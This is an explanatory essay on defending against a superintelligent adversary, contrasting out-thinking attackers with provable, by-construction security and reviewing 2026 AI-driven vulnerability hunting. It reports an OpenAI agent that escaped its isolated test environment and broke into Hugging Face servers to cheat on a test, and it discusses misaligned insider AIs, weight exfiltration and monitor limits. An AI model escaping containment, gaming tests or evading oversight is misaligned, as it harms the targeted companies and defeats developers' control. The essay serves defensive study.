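# Safety against a superintelligent adversary: winning the contest, or building systems that do not depend on winning it

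## Two kinds of defence against a more intelligent opponent

A superintelligent adversary is an opponent, whether an AI or a person using one, that is far better than any human at finding ways to reach its goal. People who work in computer security have always planned for attackers who study a system in order to break it, and until recently those attackers were human. AI safety researchers also consider that an attacker could be much cleverer than everyone who built the system, and could even be part of the system.

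There are two broad ways to defend against a more intelligent opponent. Defence by out-thinking works only while the defender finds, foresees or detects attacks better than the attacker devises them. Examples include hunting for flaws in one's own software, watching a network for intruders, and putting an equally capable AI on guard. Defence by construction uses the way a system works to prevent a specified harm whatever the attacker tries, given stated assumptions. Out-thinking gets weaker when attackers become cleverer, even if the system has not changed, whereas a construction fails only if one of its assumptions is false.

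### Who the adversary is

The adversary can be a misaligned AI inside the system, which runs on its developers' computers with their permissions but pursues ends they did not intend. It can also be an AI attacking from outside, or a person who uses either kind of AI, such as a criminal who persuades a company's own assistant to let them in.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, separates misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI is. Against misuse, the developer would train the model to refuse harmful requests, vet the people who get access, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. These measures don't restrain a model that is already inside the developer's systems, so for misalignment the plan borrows an idea from computer security and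 treats the AI as an untrusted insider, whose access the developer limits and whose actions it monitors. Shah and colleagues expect real cases to mix the two. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights.

A case from July 2026 shows how the forms overlap. OpenAI had set some of its models to attempt advanced hacking in a test environment that was supposed to be highly isolated. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the AI agent got onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (O'Brien, 2026), it used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to seek secret information that would let it cheat on the test. People had asked for hacking, but not for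 this break-in. The same agent was an insider escaping from OpenAI and an outside AI breaking into Hugging Face.

For the purposes of defence, any capable system searching for a way through counts as an adversary, even if it hates no one. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI doesn't have to go rogue to break the world*, argues that the biggest threat may come from machines that do exactly what people ask and find loopholes in software or tax law along the way.

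### The terms of a guarantee

A *threat model* is a statement of what the attacker can do, what it cannot do and what the defender is protecting. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), which proposes a design for restraining AI agents, treats the language model itself as the attacker. It assumes that the attacker knows all the safety rules and how the checks work, but can act only through a monitor and cannot rewrite the rules.

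An *exploit* is an input or sequence of actions that makes a system do something its designers meant to prevent. For example, an attacker can enter a string longer than the memory reserved for it, so that the excess overwrites neighbouring memory and redirects the program to code the attacker chose.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must always or never do. An easy example from *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) is that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials.

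*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification for every possible input. Lean is a language for writing programs and proofs that a computer can check. Its website shows a routine that looks up a number in a sorted list, with a proof that whenever the routine fails to find the number, the number is absent from the range searched. Testing could not establish this, because even two 64-bit numbers can take 2¹²⁸ combinations of values, roughly 3 × 10³⁸.

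A *proof checker* is a small program that tests whether each step of a proof is valid. In November 2026 several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the famous conjecture about prime numbers. The checkers could confirm that the proof established the formal statement, but not that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis. For that, the community relied on experts who had vetted the wording (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

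The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a narrower term, *trusted computing base (TCB)*, as the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the no-execute bit, a hardware setting that stops a processor from running stored data as instructions. Anyone who relies on this bit for defence assumes that the chip obeys it.

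They worry about what happens when a language model becomes part of the trusted base. If a monitor correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker who makes a hundred independent random attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. An attacker who deliberately looks for the remaining 1% should do better. They think provable defences on such a base may be impossible.

### The stored password

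Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gave the standard illustration of the two kinds of defence in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue published in 2017 through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In it, a security professional named Coral explains to Amber, a philanthropist, how a computer should recognise its users' passwords.

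The obvious method is to keep a file of passwords and guard it. A programmer might put the file in a special area of the disk, behind special code. Amber suggests encrypting it. But a computer that can decrypt the file to check a password must keep the decryption key somewhere, and an attacker can steal the key too. The programmer could then hide the key in a second place, encrypt it with another key, hide that key as well, and so on up to seven layers.

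Coral objects that the seven keys' hiding places would not fail independently. Somebody who has read both the encrypted file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can then read the other keys too. If each hiding place had a one in ten chance of failing, the chance of all seven failing together could therefore be close to one in ten, rather than the one in ten million expected if the failures were independent. Every extra piece of hiding code also adds another place for a bug.

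The other method is to store only a *one-way hash* of each password, which is the output of a function that is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to run backwards. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the whole file still can't log in by typing in what it contains.

In the dialogue, hashing is the first line of defence. The guarded disk remains as the second, in case somebody has secretly broken the hash function. *Salting* comes last, in case a user has chosen a weak password. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page from an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, gives an example of salting. The user's password is "rainbow". The computer picks a random string, the salt, here "Q4bL", and stores it next to the hash of "Q4bLrainbow". An attacker may have a huge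 table of the hashes of common passwords, but it will not contain that hash. A thief with the file can still try common words one at a time with the salt attached, so "rainbow" is still a weak password.

### Ordinary paranoia and security mindset

Yudkowsky uses "ordinary paranoia" to mean imagining attacks, including strange ones, and blocking each of them. He uses Schneier's phrase "security mindset" to mean ordinary paranoia plus the rarer skill of finding the assumptions behind the argument for a system's safety and redesigning the system to depend on fewer of them. For example, hashing passwords removes the assumption that nobody can read the disk, while encrypting them with seven hidden keys adds code and still depends on that assumption.

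In another of the dialogue's examples, companies sent email from an address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies, some of which included bank details. A careful person could have foreseen this, but someone with the second skill would have used an address they controlled without needing to foresee it, because they would have disliked depending on the belief that replies go nowhere.

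Coral also proposes writing down why the system is safe in plain factual statements that never mention the attacker failing. "Nobody can guess the password" becomes two claims. Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (it is as unpredictable as 50 coin tosses), and no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. The second claim rests on three others, which are that each connection allows only one attempt per second, that there are fewer than 300,000 simultaneous connections, and that the attack lasts less than a month. Together these limits allow about 780 billion guesses against 2⁵⁰ possibilities, which gives the attacker roughly one chance in 1,400.

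Stating the three limits, rather than writing only that "the password is too hard to guess", also gives people something to check. All three limits apply to guesses made through the login screen. A thief who has copied the password hashes can guess on their own machines, where nobody enforces a limit. At a billion guesses a second, a trillion guesses take 17 minutes and the full 2⁵⁰ take 13 days.

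This way of working takes more time and produces systems that do less. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral insists that nobody can add security to a finished product, and says a novel system will take at least two extra years or 50% more time to develop, whichever is less. She estimates that OpenBSD, a security-minded operating system, does less than a tenth of what the popular Ubuntu does. These are a fictional character's round numbers, but they seem to point in the right direction. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related point in the comments on the Arbital page. He said that people who advise adopting the mindset are often implicitly claiming that the extra work would be less of a burden than the attacks.

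### Why a gap in intelligence matters

Suppose a program accepts a kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Trying a billion random inputs a second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe. An intelligent attacker who understands the program may find one almost directly. This calculation, from the dialogue, explains why a record of reliable operation is such weak evidence of security. It also suggests why a more intelligent attacker poses a different problem from one who only makes more attempts.

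Arbital puts the same point in logical form. An ordinary engineer needs to find a design that works. A security engineer needs to find a design such that, for every attack the opponent can think of, the attack fails:

∃ design ∀ attack: the attack fails against the design

The attacks that "∀ attack" covers depend on the opponent. A defender can use imagination and experience to try to cover the attacks of a human of similar ability, but cannot list the options of a much more intelligent opponent. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* is named for this inability. Anyone who could predict each move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. In a stronger version, the opponent uses facts that the defender does not know. A person in the 11th century who was shown a sketch of an air conditioner would not have recognised it as a way to cool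 a house.

The defender can still predict some things. In a domain small enough to search completely, the more intelligent player has no advantage. For example, a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategy. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* also observes that people could predict where Deep Blue's moves would lead better than they could predict the moves themselves, but what they could predict was that Deep Blue would win.

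This is a serious problem for defence by out-thinking. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that existing safeguards all rely on assumptions about attackers' resources and abilities, and that these assumptions become weaker as AI agents improve. Shah and colleagues accept that supervision gets harder as the capability gap between overseer and AI widens, and plan to use AI for part of the oversight. They limit their approach to systems that could plausibly arise over the next several steps of scaling, and leave superintelligence to later work.

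Defence by construction does not, at least in principle, depend on being smarter than the opponent. Coral remarks that if a system has no way to misbehave, it does not matter that the enemy has an IQ of 160 and the designer 140, because it is "not an arm-wrestling contest". The designer has to prove something about all attacks at once instead of listing them.

### A difference of degree

"All of them" means all the attacks that the threat model allows, but an attacker may use others. The Arbital page describes a program that guards a dangerous action with a password. Its builder has proved that it never acts without the password and never answers anything except "Yep" or "Nope", and has locked the machine in a fortress. The program compares a guess with the stored password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer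 to reject. An attacker who times enough rejections can recover the password letter by letter. The proof was valid but did not cover timing. Timing here is a *side channel*, a physical or timing effect that leaks or carries information outside a system's intended inputs and outputs. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* explicitly excludes side channels from its guarantee.

Hashing also relies on the assumption that nobody can run the function backwards. This is a *hardness assumption*, an unproved belief that a mathematical problem takes too long to solve, and most cryptography rests on such assumptions. The exception is *information-theoretic security*, which holds against unlimited computing power because the attacker lacks the information needed. Guarantees about effects outside the computer also need a *world model*, a formal description of the environment used to predict those effects,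 and this description can be wrong. Specifications can be wrong too; Saxe (2026) argues in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* that they never perfectly state what people want.

Even the proof checker is open to attack. Lean accepts a proof only after a small trusted program, its kernel, has checked it, and for years people found very few serious bugs in the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models got good at finding bugs in 2026, and that the number found in the kernel and in other checkers spiked. Breitner, who works on Lean, responded by building a checker that comes with its own proof of correctness.

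The two kinds of defence differ only in degree, since both rest on assumptions that a capable attacker will test. Out-thinking the attacker depends mostly on assumptions about its ability, which the defender cannot measure if the attacker is far ahead. A good construction depends on assumptions about chips, functions and definitions, which people can write down, inspect and reduce in number. That is a real advantage, though it is hard to say how much of it remains when the attacker is far more intelligent than the defender. Arbital concludes that security that stops a superintelligence from getting what it wants is unobtainable, and that the first precaution should be never to create an AI that wants to get past its makers.

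How long can defenders stay ahead by finding and fixing flaws first when attackers have similar AI? Does advanced AI have to come with mathematical proofs of safety, and can anyone prove that a system is "safe"? Which guarantees would hold whatever an AI did, and how large a system have people verified so far? If an AI solved one of the mathematical problems that cryptography depends on, what would still be secure? Where do attackers get in when the proof is sound? Can developers avoid creating a superintelligent adversary, or do they need defences that work even if one is created?

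## Defending by finding and fixing flaws before the attacker does

Large programs contain flaws that their developers don't know about, and most software security today is a race to find them. A defender who finds a flaw first can repair it before an attacker turns it into an exploit. An attacker needs only one way past all five of the defender's steps, which are searching for flaws, sorting the real and serious ones from the rest (triage), writing a repair, installing it on every machine that runs the software, and catching the attacks that still get through.

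In 2026 AI sped up both attackers and defenders. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected companies and open-source projects so that they could repair important software first. The IAPS policy paper *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this *differential access*, which means giving defenders a capability before attackers get it.

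### Searching for flaws

Defenders start with an advantage because they have the source code, the design notes and the people who wrote the program, whereas an attacker may have only the compiled version. If the software is open source, though, the attacker can read the code too. Defenders may also get a new model earlier and have more money to run it. For example, Anthropic offered Glasswing's participants up to $100 million in credits.

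A more intelligent attacker can find flaws that the defender's tools miss, and can build a serious attack from flaws that seemed too minor to fix. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both tried Mythos Preview and found that it could chain low-severity bugs into a high-severity exploit.

These are separate skills, and *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, is useful mainly because it distinguishes them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model turns a flaw into a working exploit. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

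The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But spending on the search rose sharply at the same time, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased. In curl, a data-transfer tool whose code people had already audited heavily and scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos beats other models at finding flaws.

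Some flaws don't show in the code. Saxe gives the example of a hospital database that should show patient records only to doctors who are US citizens, but also shows them to nurse practitioners. If nobody wrote the rule down, even a superintelligent code reader can't tell that the program breaks it. The defender has an advantage here because they can ask the hospital, but somebody has to ask, and sometimes the hospital has never decided on a rule. The attacker doesn't need to know the rule as long as they know the records are valuable.

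### Triage and repair

Defenders fall behind because they can't check potential flaws as fast as AI models find them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 candidate flaws its models had found in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after each project, and more than half of those reports went out without an outside check. Maintainers had released fixes for 629 of the reported flaws, or about one in eight. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step".

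VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, got a lower figure. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in early September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, puts the number reported to maintainers but not marked fixed at 4,866. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of numbers and found that the 629 are all the flaws for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report, while the 217 are those whose ledger entry has the status "fixed". The higher figure seems fairer for this purpose. Neither covers what companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find and repair in their own products.

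Part of the backlog is new, since the ledger more than doubled in size between 8 September and 2 November. But on 22 May the dashboard already showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 repairs, according to a copy that Openwall (2026) kept on its security mailing list. Even if all 629 repairs were for those early reports, about 60% of the flaws reported by 22 May were still open five months later, unless Anthropic has since removed some as duplicates.

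False alarms and minor flaws also take up maintainers' time. Anthropic sent 45 reports to curl through Glasswing in the autumn. By early November, curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had assessed 25 of a batch of 34 reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but low in severity. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low or medium severity only in public, where more people can help with them. In one analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its finds as critical or high severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

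An attacker can skip most of this work. If an exploit runs, the flaw was real, and a false alarm wastes only computing time. An attacker also doesn't have to make sure that a change to the program won't break it for other users, which is a large part of why repair is slow. Defenders can test for false alarms in the same way, by having their own AI demonstrate each flaw before anyone reads the report. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models. Cornelißen's own small scanning service checks each flaw it finds and attaches a reproducible demonstration, and maintainers have repaired 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. The sample is tiny and comes from an interested party, but it suggests that the delay can be shortened.

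Companies with paid staff and control of their own code move faster. By May, Anthropic had reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual. Microsoft said the number of new patches it releases would keep growing for some time. It's hard to say how much safer this made anyone. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, reports seeing up to 1,000 fixes in a single update, but points out that some bugs are easier to exploit than others, so the number of fixes doesn't measure how much risk has been removed.

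### Getting the repair installed

A repair protects only the machines that install it, and attackers can find the flaw it fixes by comparing the old version of the program with the new one. This comparison used to take an expert some time, but AI makes it easy. Google's threat researchers attribute this year's rise in exploitation mostly to attackers quickly exploiting published flaws, rather than to a surge in *zero-days* (flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of them). They counted 141 newly disclosed and exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, in *Google*).

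Defenders have less and less time to fix published flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that the median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. CrowdStrike, a security company, found that 88% of attacks with a published working demonstration began within 48 hours of the demonstration's publication. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, now requires federal agencies to install fixes within three days in the worst cases.

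An AI attacker can do a lot in three days, but that may be too little time for a hospital or a power company to install an update, since it may have to test the update and then take equipment out of service. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists distribution, integration, organisational capacity and cost as barriers that delay security measures even where a fix exists. A smarter defender still faces these barriers. The law also generally bars defenders from installing a fix on a stranger's machine, while an attacker can break in anyway.

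### Catching an attack in progress

Detection should favour the defender, who decides what to record, where to put decoys and when to disconnect a machine. The attacker has to explore an unfamiliar network without doing anything that looks odd.

Suppose an attack takes 20 actions, and each has an independent 10% chance of raising an alarm that somebody acts on. The attacker then completes the attack without raising such an alarm with probability 0.9²⁰, about 12%. If the attacker imitates normal activity well enough to cut the 10% to 1%, that probability rises to 82%. Most of the protection therefore depends on how well the attacker understands what the defender regards as normal.

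Good evidence on this step is scarce. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview fully completed one of the simulated networks in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed each time. But the networks were vulnerable, and Quinn reports that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Only one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index is explicitly about defence. In one encouraging case, Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

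Defenders can also lose control of the environment, as OpenAI did before its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

### What removing 99% of the flaws achieves

Take a system with 1,000 exploitable flaws. The defender finds and removes 99% of them, which would be an extraordinary achievement, and ten remain. Suppose the attacker finds each remaining flaw with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and any one of them is enough to get in. With *n* flaws and probability *p* of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is

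1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

Removing 990 flaws has lowered the attacker's chance of finding at least one from near certainty to 97%. Removing nine more would lower it to 30%. With ten flaws left, the chance would fall below 5% only if the attacker's probability of finding each flaw were about 0.5% or less.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, which are worth changing one at a time. The second column of figures is for a more capable attacker.

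| What changes | Attacker finds each flaw with probability 0.3 | Attacker finds each flaw with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: any one of ten flaws is enough | 97% | over 99.9% |
| The attack needs a flaw in each of three layers, which have 4, 3 and 3 flaws | 33% | 85% |
| The attacker finds either all ten flaws or none | 30% | 60% |
| The defender removes a whole class that includes seven of the ten | 66% | 94% |
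| The defender removes a whole class that includes all ten | 0% | 0% |

Layered defenses help a great deal against a weaker attacker. In a web browser, for example, someone who takes over the part that displays pages still has to escape a restricted area and then get past the operating system's controls. But the benefit shrinks as the attacker improves, and it disappears if one flaw opens all three layers.

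Correlation between the flaws lowers the chance of a break-in. If all ten need the same unusual technique, an attacker finds either all of them or none, depending on whether it has the technique, so the chance falls to 30%. The defender also benefits when both sides tend to find the same flaws. If they use the same model, the defender has already removed most of what the attacker would find, and the ten remaining flaws are ones the model tends to miss. If the attacker has a 0.01 probability of finding each, its chance of breaking in is only about 10%. A more capable attacker shares fewer of the defender's blind spots, so this advantage is weakest against a superintelligent adversary.

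A defender can remove a whole class of flaw without finding the individual flaws. About two thirds of the vulnerabilities on Anthropic's dashboard that have public entries in CVE, the standard register of vulnerabilities, are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. A programming language that checks every memory access prevents most of these, including the ones nobody has found. Saxe describes a way to add similar checks to an existing program by rewriting its compiled form. The method is imperfect because the tool can misidentify which actions the programmers intended. To the extent that it works, it adds a small amount of defence by construction to a strategy that otherwise depends on out-thinking the attacker.

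### Who was ahead in 2026

By 13 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities recorded since January, about twice as many as in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted search. Some of the longer-term growth is because more organisations are now allowed to issue CVE numbers, according to the tracking site Zero Day Clock.

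Attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of these flaws so far this year, and the share exploited has stayed near 1.4%. Of the 442 CVE entries that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic, attackers had exploited two. The surge in discoveries has not produced a surge in attacks, and a VulnCheck researcher said in July that AI was helping research more than exploitation (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

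Because the total number of flaws doubled, a steady 1.4% share means that roughly twice as many were exploited. Google's own count of exploitations also grew by almost 100% (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). The 1.4% leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. It also reflects what human criminals, many of them now using AI, found worth the trouble, and they tend to take the easiest way in and ignore the rest. It therefore gives almost no information about the 0.3 in the worked example, which is the chance that a determined attacker finds a particular flaw if it tries.

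### AI defenders of equal ability

The best argument for trying to find flaws first is that defenders will have AI as capable as the attacker's, plus the source code, a head start and more computing power. Many defenders can search at once and share what they find. If the two sides think equally well, the defender could have discovered almost anything the attacker could, and earlier. Some evidence supports this. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but saw no entirely new classes of vulnerability. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (hired attacks on its own systems) in under three weeks.

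However, the head start has to be long enough for defenders to repair the flaws. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, a developer keeping to the earlier trend would have matched Mythos Preview's skill at exploitation by about November. By then Glasswing had been running for seven months, and about seven out of eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects were still unrepaired. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme into three tiers of access, so that more defenders could use its models. But finding more flaws doesn't help much if repairs can't keep up, and the experts cited in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* expect repair to remain the bottleneck.

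AI will probably speed up the later steps too, by writing and testing repairs. That means giving it permission to change important software everywhere, so defenders need to be able to trust it. An AI that searches a company's systems knows about every flaw the company hasn't yet repaired. If the AI is itself misaligned, the company has given its adversary a list of those flaws and access to the software. Defenders also lose much of the benefit of searching first if their AI falls behind the attacker's.

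### Raising the attacker's costs

A more modest goal is to make attacks slow, resource-intensive and likely to be noticed. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that a superintelligence would still face limits from computation, information theory and physics, and that defenders could build on those limits. In their example, two people try to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. As they assume AIvan is more capable, they add more layers of protection, such as moving their keys offline and shielding their equipment from radio signals. Each layer forces AIvan to use more time, computing power or energy, and raises the chance that somebody notices. The researchers describe the aim as "not invulnerability, but deliberate cost imposition". They also suggest requiring several people to approve sensitive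 actions, since an attacker may try to persuade people instead of attacking the software.

The 97% in the worked example applies to an attacker with enough time to have a fair chance of finding each flaw. If the attacker comes across flaws at random, removing 99% of them makes the first find take about a hundred times as long. A search that took a day now takes more than three months, during which the defender may detect it or replace the software. The 97% leaves out this large benefit. But an AI attacker that can obtain enough computers can run a hundred copies of itself and cut the search back to a day.

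Saxe also supports raising attackers' costs, and thinks defenders can now make it quite expensive for attackers to find and exploit bugs before defenders do, especially in the most widely used code. This seems right for ordinary crime, because criminals who face higher costs will often choose another target or give up. It is less reassuring if the attacker wants one particular thing and a single success would be irreversible. In that case, the delay helps only if defenders make good use of it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater present their argument as a hypothesis that still needs testing, and nobody can yet estimate what an attack would cost an attacker much more intelligent than the people making the estimate.

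### When the search stops finding flaws

Saxe argues that even if defenders do everything well and eventually stop finding flaws, some may remain, including easy ones that an AI can spot without outside knowledge. He borrows the security researcher Halvar Flake's comparison of searching for bugs to fishing in a murky lake. If you stop catching fish, the lake may be empty, or you may need a net instead of a rod.

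In May, a search of curl with Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability, of low severity, but that was poor evidence that little remained to find. Curl had already been through years of audits and several AI scanners. By early November, Anthropic's later reports had led to six more confirmed vulnerabilities, and others were still waiting for assessment. Some may have arrived with new code. All six were minor, which reflects well on curl.

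Defenders can estimate how many flaws remain somewhat better by comparing two independent searches than by counting searches that find nothing. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish appear in a second catch. If two independent searches of a program each find 100 flaws, and 80 of these are common to both, the estimated total is 100 × 100 / 80 = 125. Together the searches found 120 different flaws, so about five remain.

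The estimate covers only flaws that searches of that kind can catch. By November Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 ledger entries as duplicates. *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the count is not a sign, as Garrity took it to be, that other people were finding the same flaws while the reports sat waiting. Anthropic's models were finding the same flaws repeatedly, which would be expected if few flaws remained, but also if many remained and the models kept searching in the same way. A superintelligent attacker would search differently and could find flaws that these searches miss.

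## The argument that advanced AI must be secured by mathematical proof

However long defenders search for flaws, they can't show that none remain. In *Provably safe systems*, MIT physicist Max Tegmark and AI researcher Steve Omohundro argue that people should run powerful AI only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it meets human requirements. The paper's subtitle is "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.

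### Why a proof would help against a cleverer opponent

The argument starts from the damage a single failure could do. In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said that guardrails try to prevent harm, but that against a superintelligent adversary "trying is not enough". If one successful attack lets the adversary start a nuclear war or release an engineered pandemic, the defender needs the attack to be impossible, not just difficult.

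No attacker, however intelligent, can break the laws of physics or prove a false statement in a sound system of logic (one whose rules lead only from true statements to true ones). A persuasive AI might convince somebody that 91 is prime, but it could not write a proof that a correct checker would accept, because 91 is 7 × 13.

Proofs are also far easier to check than to find. A proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Even with only two symbols, there are 2³⁰⁰ strings of length 300, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. To check a proof, a program only has to go through it once and test each step. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, written in about 300 lines of Python.

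They expected AI to get good at searching for proofs, partly by splitting them into pieces, as programmers do when they convince themselves that their code works. If a proof of length 40 in the two-symbol alphabet splits into two independent halves, the number of candidates falls from 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) to 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ (about two million). This prediction has held up well. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) reports that an AI agent, with some guidance from a person, wrote a Lean proof of about 28,600 lines in 233 files, which an independent checker accepted.

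If all this is right, people can let an AI they don't trust write both a program and the proof that it is safe, without having to understand either. They write the specification, keep the AI away from the checker, and run the program only if the checker accepts the proof. If the AI hides a backdoor in the program, no valid proof will exist, as long as the specification rules out that backdoor.

The specification and the checker are therefore the main things people have to trust. The checker is short enough for many people to inspect, and the bugs found in Lean's kernel in 2026 are a good reason to keep it short or to use several checkers. But the checker also has to run on a chip that works as its designers intended, and somebody has to stop people from running the program unchecked. Much of the paper is about those two problems.

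### Proof-carrying code, hardware and contracts

*Proof-carrying code* is software that comes with a formal proof that it will meet certain specifications when run. George Necula proposed it in a 1998 thesis. For example, a computer's owner might forbid programs from reading memory outside their own area. The programmer supplies a proof that the program obeys this rule, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. The owner doesn't need to know who wrote the program or why. Early uses covered modest properties, such as type safety, which stops a program from treating one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI can find proofs of much stronger properties, including that an AI never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons.

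An attacker could avoid the check by running the program on a different computer. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose *provably compliant hardware*, such as a graphics processor (the kind of chip most AI runs on) that can't run code without a valid proof. For a program on such a chip, the restriction would be like a law of physics. It would also constrain people who download an open model and remove its safety training, if they had no other hardware to run it on.

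*Provable contracts* apply the same idea to physical actions. Secure hardware inside a drone or a factory machine would check that an action meets a formal rule before allowing it. This generalises the smart contracts on blockchains, which are programs that carry out a transaction only if coded conditions are met. If its sensors detected tampering, the device would erase its cryptographic keys. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that an attacker could therefore disable the device by setting off the sensors deliberately.

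People would also sometimes need to change the rules, and *provable meta-contracts* would govern how, for example by specifying a vote. Some way to change the rules seems unavoidable, but a vote gives an attacker who can't break a contract a reason to influence the voters.

Tegmark and Omohundro would first secure nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, then AI chips and the factories that make them. They accept that this would be inconvenient and might cost trillions of dollars. They compare that cost with a world economy of about $105 trillion in 2023 and ask how much human survival is worth.

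### Guaranteed Safe AI

Most of the harms that worry people happen outside the computer, so a proof about a program's outputs isn't enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Tegmark, Omohundro and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework in which a safety guarantee consists of a world model, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

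In a self-driving car, for example, the AI proposes a manoeuvre. The world model covers the car's brakes, the road and everything that nearby drivers might do. It doesn't have to predict which of these things the drivers will do, because the manoeuvre can be required to be safe for all of them. If the verifier can show that the risk of a collision is below the limit in the specification, the car goes ahead. Otherwise a simpler backup controller takes over and brings the car to a safe state. Monitors also compare what is happening with the world model, so that the backup can take over if the model is wrong.

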